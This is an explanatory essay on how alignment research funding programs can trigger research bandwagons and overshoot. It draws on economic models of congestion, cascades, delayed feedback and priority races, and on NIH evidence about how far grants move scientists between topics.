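# How Funding Programs for Neglected Alignment Problems Can Start New Research Fashions

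## Steering programs, bandwagons and overshoot

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend without causing harm. It covers several problems. Some researchers look inside neural networks to try to work out what they compute (interpretability), some look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors (scalable oversight), and a smaller group designs safeguards meant to hold even if a system works against its operators (control).

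Researchers have divided their attention very unevenly among these problems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort every paper accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences, and found 657 on interpretability, 164 on scalable oversight and 9 on control. Part of that gap comes from where people publish. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey by Arb Research that also covers preprints and blog posts, lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone. But its list is also uneven, with 44 outputs on sparse coding (a way of splitting a network's activity into separate, readable features) and 6 on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. The survey's counts are rough, because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and a commenter found apparently invented titles in one of them.

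A funder who looks at such a spread may decide that the next researcher would do more good on debate than on sparse coding, and that researchers won't correct the imbalance by themselves. We have some reason to think they won't. The *Shallow review* says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone can already write a paper about. A problem with no settled method, no shared code and few senior people is a poor career choice, even for a student who believes that it matters.

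The funder can of course be wrong about which problems deserve more people. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) came with a warning that its list of wanted topics leaned toward areas its own evaluators knew, and was not a ranking of what matters most. (Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

### What calls, prizes and fellowships pay for

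A steering program is a call for proposals, a prize or a fellowship that a funder uses to try to move researchers toward a problem it thinks is neglected.

In a call for proposals, a funder pays in advance for work that applicants describe. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million through its 2025 call, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The money could cover computing, salaries for a project of six months to two years, the start-up costs of an academic lab, or a new organisation. Open Philanthropy steered applicants through its list of 21 research areas. It starred its favourites, put a dagger on those for which it set a high bar, and asked applicants considering several areas to avoid the ones with daggers.

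Funders award a prize after someone has produced a result. Entrants cover their own costs, and most win nothing, so a prize mainly draws people who can afford to work without guaranteed pay or who were already close to a result. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition is an example from the wider safety field. OpenAI planned a competition closer to alignment itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk about the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, Burns (2023) mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but according to a note on the transcript, OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into a grants program. The same money can evidently fund either prizes or grants, though it would reach different people.

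A fellowship pays for a person's time and training. In Anthropic's Fellows Program, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, fellows work for four months with a mentor from the company and about $15,000 of computing a month. They do not need a doctorate or earlier machine-learning experience. Fellows choose from projects that mentors pitch instead of bringing their own topics, which gives the funder much more control over direction than a call for proposals does. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar program of about five months, with a stipend, computing, mentors and a list of priority areas.

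Some fellowships also steer research by keeping people in a field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* provides smaller budgets, such as $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but doesn't cover tuition or living costs. Fellows can apply to extend it each year if their research stays on cooperative AI (the study of how AI systems can cooperate) and the foundation has the money.

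### Fast growth and too many people

A bandwagon is a rapid rise in work on a topic that happens partly because others are joining. If a new tool makes a problem tractable and a hundred researchers each take it up for that reason alone, the rise is not a bandwagon, however rapid it is.

A funded topic is in overshoot when its latest entrants contribute less there than they would have elsewhere. This can be true even when the average contribution is high. If the first twenty researchers did superb work but the twenty-first would have been more useful on something else, the topic is in overshoot.

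A growth curve therefore can't show overshoot. If the 9 conference papers on control became 90, control might still be the place where one more researcher does the most good. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical safety staff across the whole field at about 600 people in 2025, up from an estimated 300 in 2022, with a fitted growth rate of 21% a year. But a commenter under the post estimated that the number of people building AI capabilities grows by 30 to 40% a year. If that is right, safety staff have grown in number but shrunk relative to capabilities staff. The post describes its staff numbers as intuitive guesses based on team pages and outputs, and the commenter's figure is no firmer. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research worldwide, found something similar when it counted articles. *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023,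 reports that safety research was growing fast but remained a tiny part of AI research.

Conversely, a topic that is no longer growing much can still have too many people working on it, and this is harder to notice. Open Philanthropy came close to alleging overshoot when it asked for work that would diversify "beyond sparse autoencoders", the main tool of sparse coding and, by its account, the most widely studied approach to finding features inside networks. This request reflects a funder's judgement rather than a measurement.

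Overshoot is hard to measure because it depends on what a topic's new researchers would otherwise have done. When a researcher leaves debate for interpretability, alignment loses the work she would have done on debate, but it loses nothing when a physicist joins who would otherwise have stayed in physics. So if the only question is how much alignment research gets done, the same crowded topic can be in overshoot with respect to the debate researcher but not the physicist.

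### Where the growth comes from

Suppose a funder launches a program and the number of papers per year on its topic rises from 10 to 50. The 40 extra papers can come from four sources: people new to alignment, people who moved from another alignment problem, old work under a new description, and work that would have appeared without the program.

Funders usually say they want new people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* required no earlier experience in alignment, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* sought researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Most of the growth at the conferences does come from outside the established safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* could link 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to a safety organisation or funder on its list, but only 150 of the 954 it could check for 2026. The 150 is a lower bound,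 because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and covered only listed organisations. Unaffiliated authors are also not necessarily newcomers, since some may have worked for years on the same questions when those questions went by another name.

A fall in an alignment problem's share of papers does not show that researchers left it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), an analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, found that agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 1% in 2025. Over the same years, safety papers rose from 0.5% of about 6,900 papers to 6.4% of about 20,200, so agent foundations had roughly 6 papers in 2020 and 13 in 2025. The topic probably grew, or at worst stood still, while other topics grew much faster. Showing that people moved would require tracking individual researchers from one topic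 to the next.

Relabelling is describing existing work in a funder's terms without changing the work. Thematic funding creates this temptation because, as *Matching Researchers to Funding Calls* (2026) notes, it comes with priorities that researchers must meet or adapt to. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) offers suggestive evidence from medicine. It compared project descriptions with the resulting publications in large European and American programs, and found that the funders' priorities clearly reshaped the portfolio of projects, while the content of the publications shifted more moderately. Relabelling would produce that gap, but so would slow-moving science, and the study itself points to structural constraints on how health knowledge is produced.

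Researchers who reword their papers to suit a funder can easily distort counts of alignment papers. Both Silva and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified papers by title and abstract, which are the parts that take the least work to reword.

A surge also includes work that would have appeared without the program. Machine learning has grown so fast that such work can make up most of the surge. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR, a leading conference, grew roughly nineteenfold between 2017 and 2025. A topic that only kept its share of the conference would have grown just as much without any program. A grant can also pay for a project that a lab had already decided to do, in which case its real effect is on what the lab does with the money it saves.

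In the invented example, suppose that 15 of the 40 extra papers would have appeared anyway, 10 are relabelled, 10 come from people who left other alignment problems and 5 come from newcomers. The 15 must be subtracted first, because newcomers and movers can also arrive for reasons unrelated to the program. The funder will report growth of 40 papers in its annual report. Alignment research as a whole has gained 5, plus or minus the difference between how many papers the movers wrote and how many they would have written had they stayed.

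### Showing that a program caused a surge

Safety's share of papers at the three conferences covered in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. OpenAI announced $10 million in alignment grants in December 2023, but the timing alone doesn't show that the grants caused the increase. Research projects take months or years, so many of the 2024 papers must have been under way before any grant arrived, and much else happened in AI over the same period.

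To show that a program changed the amount of work on a topic, researchers first need to count that work before and after the program, using the same definition both times. The later count should extend long enough for funded projects to finish. The earlier count should cover several years, because if the topic was already doubling annually, the program will look successful whatever the funder does.

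Estimating a program's effect also requires a comparison topic that was growing at a similar rate, drew on similar researchers, and had no program. The estimated effect is the funded topic's growth minus the comparison topic's growth. This estimate is too large if researchers leave the comparison topic for the funded one. If ten researchers move, the funded topic gains ten and the comparison topic loses ten, so the estimated effect is twenty even though the funded topic gained only ten. A good comparison topic has to be similar enough to be affected by the same outside events, but distant enough not to lose researchers to the program.

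The hardest part is separating the program's effect from the effects of whatever arrived with it. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) presented a new research direction in the same announcement that released open-source code for it and launched the grants. Any of these could have drawn people in. A comparison topic doesn't help separate them, because it had none of the three. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost would isolate the effect of the money on the winners, since both groups had the paper and the code. But it would miss the announcement's effect on everyone who read it, including people who never applied, and that may be the larger part of a bandwagon. Another approach is to find similar papers that came out with code but no grants, and see how much work followed them.

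Few studies meet all of these conditions, so the case for or against steering programs rests on weaker kinds of evidence. A formal model, which derives crowding from assumptions about what researchers want and know, can show that a funder's program could cause overshoot and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary cutoff decides who gets funded, as with the narrow winners and losers. This gives the best evidence on cause, but it covers only people near the cutoff, and usually in fields with far more grants than alignment has. Matched comparisons pair a funded topic or researcher with a similar unfunded one. They can cover many more cases, but funders pick topics they find promising, and those topics might have grown without the funding.

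Case histories are better for explaining how a surge happens, because they can establish the order of events and what the people involved said at the time about their reasons. They are a poor guide to how often surges happen, since people tend to write up the dramatic ones.

Counts of papers show the size and timing of a surge but not its cause, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* explicitly does not try to attribute causes. The counts also depend heavily on which papers the counter includes. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the Observatory had to write its own definition because the field has no widely accepted one. By Silva's count, interpretability made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) as the largest area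 from 2020 to 2022. Both counts rest on a few dozen papers for 2020, so perhaps neither deserves much weight. But a study of any program from those years would have to choose one of them as its baseline.

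## Models of why researchers crowd into a funded topic

Formal models suggest at least four reasons why the number of researchers on a topic could overshoot. Researchers may judge a topic by how well the people already on it are doing, copy each other, train for years based on old information, or race to solve a problem first. Economists built most of these models to study patents, engineers or consumers, so the models need some adapting before they can be applied to a steering program.

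### Congestion

Suppose that n researchers on a topic together produce 20n − n² units of useful research, and that each would produce 4 units elsewhere. The net gain to research is 20n − n² − 4n, or 16n − n². The gain is 39 with three researchers, peaks at 64 with eight, and falls back to 0 with sixteen.

If anyone can join a topic and everyone shares the credit equally, researchers will keep joining until there are sixteen. With n researchers, each gets the average output of 20 − n units, compared with 4 units elsewhere. The ninth researcher joins because she can expect 11 units. But her arrival lowers the average of the other eight from 12 to 11, so the topic's total rises by only 3 units, less than she would have produced elsewhere, and overshoot begins. Seven more people join for the same reason, and once there are sixteen, each produces 4 units, the same as if the topic had never existed.

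All sixteen could know the formula and still join, because most of the loss each one causes falls on the others.

A topic this good would not be neglected under free entry, so a funder who finds only three people working on it should ask what kept others away. Suppose it was a career penalty that each researcher values at 13 units, perhaps because few departments hire in the area. Offering each entrant support worth 5 units then raises the number of researchers to eight, while cancelling the whole penalty raises it to sixteen and wipes out the gain. Thirteen researchers yield the same 39 units as the original three, so the program does more harm than good once a fourteenth joins.

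The formula is pessimistic in assuming that total output falls after the tenth researcher. In most topics, extra people would more plausibly repeat each other's work, so the total would level off. The sixteen would still gain nothing overall, because under free entry people keep joining until the average equals what they could produce elsewhere, whatever the shape of the curve. The result depends much more on equal sharing. If latecomers get only what earlier researchers leave, and know it, the ninth researcher expects 3 units and works elsewhere.

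### Informational cascades

Everyone in the congestion example knows how good the topic is, but hardly anyone knows this about a neglected problem, so people may look to each other for clues. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hunch about its value and can see what earlier people did, but not why. An informational cascade starts when someone's best choice is to follow the others regardless of her own hunch.

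A funder's announcement can be the first public clue. Suppose a topic is equally likely to be promising or a dead end, each researcher's hunch is right 60% of the time, and the funder's judgement is right only 55% of the time.

1. The funder announces a program. The odds that the topic is promising are now 11 to 9, or 55%.
2. The first researcher has a good feeling about the topic, which raises her estimate to 65%. She joins. (With doubts, she would have put it at 45% and stayed out.)
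3. The second researcher sees her join and infers that she had a good feeling. He has doubts himself, and they bring his estimate back down to 55%. He joins anyway.
4. The third researcher knows that the second would have joined whatever he thought, so she learns nothing from his joining. If she has doubts, she is in exactly his position, and she joins too. So does the hundredth.

A hundred people are now working on the topic because of one mediocre announcement and one person's favorable hunch, and the topic has a 35% chance of being a dead end. If 101 researchers had first voted secretly on their hunches, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

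A better-informed funder doesn't necessarily help. If researchers think the funder is right 70% of the time, even the first researcher to choose joins despite her doubts, and the whole field acts on the funder's opinion alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly prove that if the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the rest, everyone copies her, and people further down the line do worse than if she had been slightly less well informed. They also show that a vague public announcement made before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off than no announcement would.

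Cascades start quickly in their model even without an announcement. Even if hunches are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%. If hunches are right 60% of the time, their formula gives a 37% chance that the eventual cascade goes the wrong way.

A cascade is also easy to break, because so little information supports it. In the example, one discouraging public result, no more reliable than a single researcher's hunch, would be enough to make people with doubts start staying out, however many had already joined. Regular public news therefore helps a lot. When hunches are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public news ever arrives, and 0.98 if about ten pieces of news have arrived along the way. As a possible real case they cite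 84 growers in a New Mexico village. The share planting a new hybrid corn went from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then down to 3% two years later, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. (That could equally be a story about people trying something and learning that they didn't like it.)

Researchers don't closely match the people in the model. They read each other's papers and argue about them, so they see reasons as well as actions. They also don't face an all-or-nothing choice, since a researcher can give a new topic a tenth of her time. According to the paper, behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. A cascade seems most likely among newcomers, who have weak hunches about alignment and have to commit a whole fellowship or doctorate at once.

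Under congestion, each arrival makes the topic less attractive to the next person, so there is no bandwagon, but overshoot can still occur. In a cascade, the second researcher joins because the first one did. This can happen even if the funder spends nothing, through the program's signal effect alone, which is the part of its pull that comes from what people infer about the topic's importance and prospects. Money makes that inference harder, because a researcher's decision to join is weaker evidence that she believes in the topic when she takes a grant to work on it.

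### Delayed feedback

Too many people can also enter a field because they respond to conditions that no longer hold by the time they arrive. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, applied this idea to American engineering. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the cycle with the founding of NASA in 1958, which raises the demand for engineers. Training new engineers takes years, so wages jump and employers complain of a shortage. Students notice the wages and enrol. When they graduate about four years later, wages drop and people talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, and four years after that there are too few engineers again. On a supply and demand diagram, this cycle traces a cobweb around the long-run equilibrium.

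The congestion formula produces the same swings if researchers arrive in cohorts. Suppose each cohort works on the topic for a few years and then leaves, and the number of people in the next cohort is two-thirds of the output per person that students saw when they chose. A neglected topic starts with two researchers, who produce 18 units each. The next four cohorts have about 12, 5, 10 and 7 people. Cohort sizes are approaching eight, the best size, but every second cohort is too big. If students responded more strongly, with more than one entrant per unit of output per person, the swings would grow.

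Freeman's cobweb model assumes that students expect today's conditions to last, which is doubtful. The evidence from engineering is mixed. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, a thesis that reran the model for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986, found that it tracked enrolment accurately, with research spending and starting salaries among the important factors. But *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand also fits the data reasonably well. Both models are consistent with enrolment following salaries, since students who think ahead also pay attention to salaries. If Ryoo and Rosen are right, swings in enrolment should be milder than in a pure cobweb model. A discussion reported by the National Academies questioned whether their model applies to people with doctorates, who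 have much longer lags and different chances to switch fields.

How far this applies to alignment depends on how people enter the field. Anthropic's fellows train for four months, so a topic has little time to become crowded before they finish. But a student who starts a doctorate because two-year grants are plentiful will graduate after those grants have run out. The National Academy of Engineering similarly says that since 1990, immigration has let the number of engineers adjust within about a year, making the cycles faster and the wage changes smaller. Short fellowships for people who already have most of the skills could have the same effect on an alignment topic.

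### Racing to be first

Scientists get most of their credit for being the first to solve a problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) asked how a fixed number of researchers would divide themselves among many open problems if only the first to solve each one collected the reward. They set that reward equal to the solution's value to society, so any misallocation in the model has to come from the competition to be first.

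In the simplest case, two researchers choose between two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. The expected value is 1.5 whether they split up or both take the better problem, so over a single period the two arrangements are equally good for society. But each researcher expects 0.75 from sharing the better problem and only 0.375 from working alone on the other, so both choose the better one.

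If they get a second period to work on whatever is still unsolved, splitting up becomes the better plan, at about 2.55 against 2.50. If nobody solves the valuable problem in the first period, they can try again in the second, and somebody may already have solved the other one. But each researcher would get only half the benefit of leaving a better set of problems for later, and almost none in a large field, so people tackle the good problems too soon.

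That loss is tiny, but it becomes much bigger when there are many researchers and new problems keep arriving. When someone wins a race, everyone else on that problem bears the cost of moving to a new one, and researchers don't consider this cost to others when they join. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model, these effects reduce the value of all research to what it would be if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that attracts any researchers. Using a distribution of values based on patent data, they estimate very roughly that competition achieves 28% of the best possible value, or 17% as the switching cost approaches zero. In an earlier version of the model, where researchers can't move on after a race ends, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one. The two calculations use different distributions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests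 that timing and turnover can matter much more than crowding at any one moment.

I would not apply the 28% to alignment. The model assumes that new problems appear regardless of what researchers solve, but in a young field people often discover the next good problem by solving the last one. Hopenhayn and Squintani say that this would remove part of the loss. Delay may also do more harm in alignment than in their model, if a solution is useful only when found before some more capable system arrives.

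A steering program can weaken the race or intensify it. Money for a neglected topic pulls people away from popular ones, and Hopenhayn and Squintani mention subsidies for drugs against rare diseases as a precedent. But they warn that some prizes may lead researchers to compete over a few high-profile breakthroughs. A large enough prize could turn a neglected problem into one of those. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, are more pessimistic about prizes. In their model, firms race toward easy projects of lower value. Correcting this would require a policy that takes account of inventions firms could have made but didn't, and an ordinary prize rewards only what someone has produced.

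### When ambition spreads researchers out

Philosophers of science have used very similar models to reach the more optimistic conclusion that competition for a prize can spread researchers across methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models, which is less likely to succeed. If every chemist chooses the more promising method, the community has no fallback if X-rays fail. But a chemist who wants to win a prize may do better with the less promising method, because it has fewer rivals and she would have little chance of winning among a large crowd using X-rays.

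Chemists who each seek the prize can divide themselves between methods almost as well as possible. Suppose 100 chemists choose between X-rays, which would succeed with probability 50% given unlimited staff, and building models, which would succeed with probability 40%. Assume, as Kitcher does, that only one method can work. Suppose also that returns diminish quickly, with ten chemists giving a method about 63% of its maximum chance of success. By Kitcher's formulas, the prize-seekers settle at about 56 on X-rays and 44 on models, while the best split is about 51 and 49. Either split gives the community an 89% chance of finding the structure, compared with 50% if everyone uses X-rays.

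Kitcher's chemists divide a group's prospects by the number of people in it, the same rule that caused the problem in the congestion example. The outcome is better here because the alternative is crowded too. If sixteen researchers must choose between two identical topics, each producing 20n − n² with n researchers, eight will choose each, which is also the best arrangement. More generally, according to Hopenhayn and Squintani, competition allocates researchers correctly when the gap between what an entrant gets and what she adds, as a proportion of what she adds, is the same on every topic.

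So a funder should worry more about overshoot when newcomers leave thinly staffed topics than when they leave crowded ones. A funder can also reduce output by disturbing a good balance. In the example with two identical topics, a bonus worth 4 units on one topic draws two people from the other, and total output falls from 192 to 184.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the most extreme version of these incentives, the rule that the first discoverer gets all the credit, however close rivals were. He argues that the rule allocates researchers especially well when a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this argument assumes findings replicate, and that the rule discourages anyone from checking. The objection seems right to me for a new topic with unsettled methods, because a second team that gets the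 same answer provides useful evidence.

Kitcher's result also requires researchers to have a fair idea of how promising each method is and how many people are using it. He defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists make every day. Those judgements are probably least reliable for the problems that steering programs target, where few people have tried anything and the funder's opinion may be the main evidence available.

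### A topic that needs at least six people

In the models so far, the first researcher on a topic is always the most productive. That may be wrong for a topic with no shared code and nobody qualified to review a paper on it. Critical mass is the number of researchers below which a topic cannot sustain review, replication, shared tools and training. Suppose critical mass is six in the congestion example, so five or fewer researchers produce nothing, and the earlier formula applies to six or more.

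| Researchers on the topic | Net gain, original example | Net gain, nothing produced below six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 39 | −12 |
| 5 | 55 | −20 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Now a cautious funder who pays for three researchers does worse than one who does nothing. The three produce nothing on the topic and each give up 4 units elsewhere, a net loss of 12, whereas a crowd of sixteen breaks even. Spreading researchers over several topics is no safer. Nine divided equally among three such topics lose 36 units, while nine on one topic gain 63, though eight would gain more.

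Nobody will start this topic alone, since a lone researcher would give up 4 units and get nothing in return. Once five people are working on it, a sixth can expect 14 units, and the topic then grows to sixteen people without further help. Kitcher found the same kind of trap in a version of his model where a method yields little until enough people use it. A community can get stuck with everyone on one method because a single defector achieves nothing. His remedy is for several people to "jump ship together", for instance when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the graduate students follow. Hopenhayn and Squintani conjecture that their findings would survive a slow start of this kind, provided that cases in which nobody enters are set aside, so their warning about overinvestment doesn't cover a topic that attracts no one.

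A funder who suspects a threshold has to weigh the risk of a program that is too small against the risk of one that grows too large. Suppose the program can only stay at three researchers or grow uncontrolled to sixteen. The small program gains 39 units if there is no threshold and loses 12 if there is one, while the large one breaks even in both cases. The small program is then the better choice unless the funder thinks a threshold is more than about 76% likely. If the funder can stop growth at eight, that likelihood no longer matters, because eight researchers gain 64 units with or without a threshold.

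The number six is invented, and only evidence can show how many people a real research topic needs. The example also ignores changes over time. Three researchers who publish nothing for two years might still write the code that lets three others join them, in which case the cautious program would have started slowly but not been wasted.

### Which fact would point to which mechanism

The mechanisms can all produce a rapid rise, so a funder who wants to choose a sensible rule needs other evidence.

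| Mechanism | What to look for | Program rule it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Output per researcher falls as people join, much as they expected | A cap on awards, or smaller awards as the topic fills |
| Cascade | Newcomers have private doubts, and minor bad news stops entry | Independent assessments before the announcement, then scheduled public reviews |
| Delayed feedback | Entry follows conditions when training began, and swings more where training is longer | Funding plans and end dates published years ahead, along with the number of people in training |
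| Racing | Teams publish the same result almost together, and the losers change topic | Separate questions for separate teams, and credit for replication |
| Threshold | Output per researcher rises as the first people join | Enough awards at once to pass the threshold, or none |

Funders could collect some of the missing evidence with little extra effort by asking applicants, in confidence, how promising they think the topic is and how much they would expect to produce if twice as many people were working on it. Applicants who expect a crowd and still think the topic is worth their time are behaving as in the congestion model. Applicants who privately doubt the topic, but reason that so many others can't be wrong, are in a cascade. Applicants have a motive to sound enthusiastic, so their answers would be more credible if reviewers never saw them.

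A cap on awards also works only if it limits entry. If rejected applicants pursue the topic with other funding, eight funded researchers can still end up among sixteen. A rule that helps under one mechanism can also do harm under another. Hiding the number of applicants makes potential entrants rely on their own judgement, which a funder should want if the danger is a cascade. If the danger is congestion, potential entrants need that number to see that the topic is full. A cap of five would limit overshoot in the original congestion example, but in the threshold version it would fix the outcome at the worst result in the table.

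## How far grant money alone moves researchers

The researchers in the congestion example switch topics as soon as another offers them more. Real researchers who switch also give up equipment, contacts and years of specialised knowledge, so a funder may have to pay far more to attract them. The most direct estimate of how much more comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of how biomedical scientists responded to targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

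### Requests for applications at the NIH

The NIH awards most of its grants to scientists who propose their own topics, but it also issues one-off requests for applications. According to Myers, each request usually sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors or therapy for opioid abuse. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in what they fund. A director of the National Institute of Mental Health said one aim was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". So the NIH uses the requests to steer research, although Congress also has some influence over their topics. Myers found no sign that the requests went mainly to topics that were already hot, which scientists might have been entering anyway.

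To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each request with the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For two documents a and b, it adds up a score over all topics j:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) is how common topic j is across the literature, and λ(j, x) depends on how many times document x uses it. The square root appears once for each document, so a shared topic that is a hundredth as common counts a hundred times as much. A shared mention of mice adds little to the measured similarity of two abstracts, while a shared mention of an obscure protein adds a lot.

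*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) describes data on 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a request for grant applications. The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800, and those who applied were mostly already working on something very close to the request's topic. Being in the top 1% for similarity affected whether a scientist applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

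Measuring the effect of money is harder, because a large purse also attracts rivals. If a scientist expects a crowd, she may stay away from a request that she would otherwise have found attractive, and a simple comparison of large and small purses will then understate the pull of money. Myers handled this in three steps:

1. He estimated each scientist's probability of applying from the purse, the similarity score and other features of the request.
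2. He added up the probabilities for everyone else, which gave the number of rivals a scientist should expect.
3. He estimated the decision to apply again, this time holding the expected number of rivals fixed.

Holding rivals fixed raised the estimated effect of money by roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the version of the model. Similarity still mattered much more. In the versions that measure both in standard deviations (the typical distance from the average), an increase of one standard deviation in similarity had three to six times the effect of the same increase in money.

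The method assumes that one scientist's closeness to a topic affects other scientists only through competition. That would be wrong if colleagues with similar expertise talked each other into applying, creating a small bandwagon. Myers spoke to some applicants and heard nothing to suggest this had happened, but that is weak evidence.

### The price of a small change

Myers estimates that a scientist would need about four times as much expected grant funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her past work. He gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one of average similarity. He estimates that she would need four times the expected funding to find the second project as attractive as the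 first, even though most outsiders would call them the same line of work.

Myers (2024) gives the elasticity as about 0.1 in his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, meaning that 10% more expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's next project by about 1%.

Expected funding is the amount requested multiplied by the chance of winning it. In one of Myers's samples, applicants for ordinary NIH grants asked for about $1.9 million on average and had roughly even odds, so their expected funding was about $950,000. Four times that is $3.8 million, which means even a guaranteed award would have to be twice the usual size.

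The NIH paid a premium much smaller than this. Targeted awards were about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area, or 12 to 22% larger when Myers compared awards made to the same scientist. The requests still attracted enough applicants, because they drew people whose research was already close to the requested topics.

Myers mentions several things behind this price, including individual pieces of lab equipment that cost more than $100,000, specialised knowledge, and researchers' preferences. The NIH aims its requests at gaps, so some of researchers' reluctance to switch may be dislike of those particular topics rather than the difficulty of switching. A funder has to overcome both, but training and equipment would help only with the difficulty of switching.

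### Who applied and what winning changed

Targeted grants also drew more productive scientists, and Myers concludes that this may more than offset the grants' extra cost. He separated the effect of winning from proposal quality by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances differed because of unrelated NIH budget constraints. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what NIH had requested.

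Applicants in both groups had published about 17 papers as first or last author before applying, so a funder could not have used earlier paper counts to predict which group would publish more. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published an average of 10.3 such papers and the open applicants 9.0. These raw averages include unsuccessful applicants, so they don't measure the effect of a grant. New investigators made up 20% of applicants to the targeted requests, compared with 26% in the open competitions.

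It isn't clear how long the winners stay on the new topic. In 2019, before the paper came out, Myers wrote that the changes faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he called them persistent. A one-off grant could redirect a career, for better or worse, if the changes last. If they fade, researchers drift back to their old topics, which limits the program's benefits but also any overshoot.

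### The pivot penalty

Even a researcher whose grant covers the cost of moving to a new field may do less influential work after she moves. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied this in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the mix of journals she cited in new work with the mix she had cited before, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no journals in common). They found that the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. The decline was steep, had grown over five decades, and also appeared when outside events such as the Covid-19 pandemic prompted the move.

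In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

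Using the journals researchers cite to detect changes of topic would be a serious problem in alignment. The same few machine-learning conferences publish work on most alignment problems, and some researchers publish only preprints or blog posts. A researcher who moved from sparse coding to control might keep citing much the same venues, so the measure could miss the move almost entirely.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether a steering program did any good. Few people work on a neglected problem, so a paper on it has few potential citers. A researcher who did exactly what the funder hoped for may still look less successful to a hiring committee. She'll want compensation for that harm to her career, but it isn't a loss to alignment research.

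Biomedical researchers also seem to gain from staying specialised. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that being one standard deviation more specialised was associated with about 26% more citations per paper. The reward was largest early in a career.

### Can ordinary grants create a crowd?

If biomedicine is a guide, money alone from a program of ordinary size probably won't draw many established scientists away from distant topics, but it can still attract many applicants from nearby ones. Myers puts the number of potential applicants at about 140,000, so if each has a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying, an average request for applications draws about 77. By his estimates, increasing the total funding on offer by one standard deviation would bring about 33 more, even after the expected competition deterred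 some people. A small topic next to a large field could fill up quickly this way.

Applying for a grant takes much less effort than moving into a new field. The funder decides how many applicants to support, and those it rejects have little reason to retrain at their own expense. At the NIH, they can revise their proposals and enter them in the open competition, but if few do, capping the number of awards should work well to limit how many established scientists move.

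High switching costs can even be useful. Myers's slides present a model by Acemoglu (2011) in which scientists divide their effort between a technology that is valuable now and one that might become valuable later. They put more effort into the first than is best for society, and competition widens the gap. Scientists who are stuck in an unfashionable field help correct this, because they are already working in it if it becomes valuable. The same costs could trap people in a topic that has become too crowded, although Myers didn't study that.

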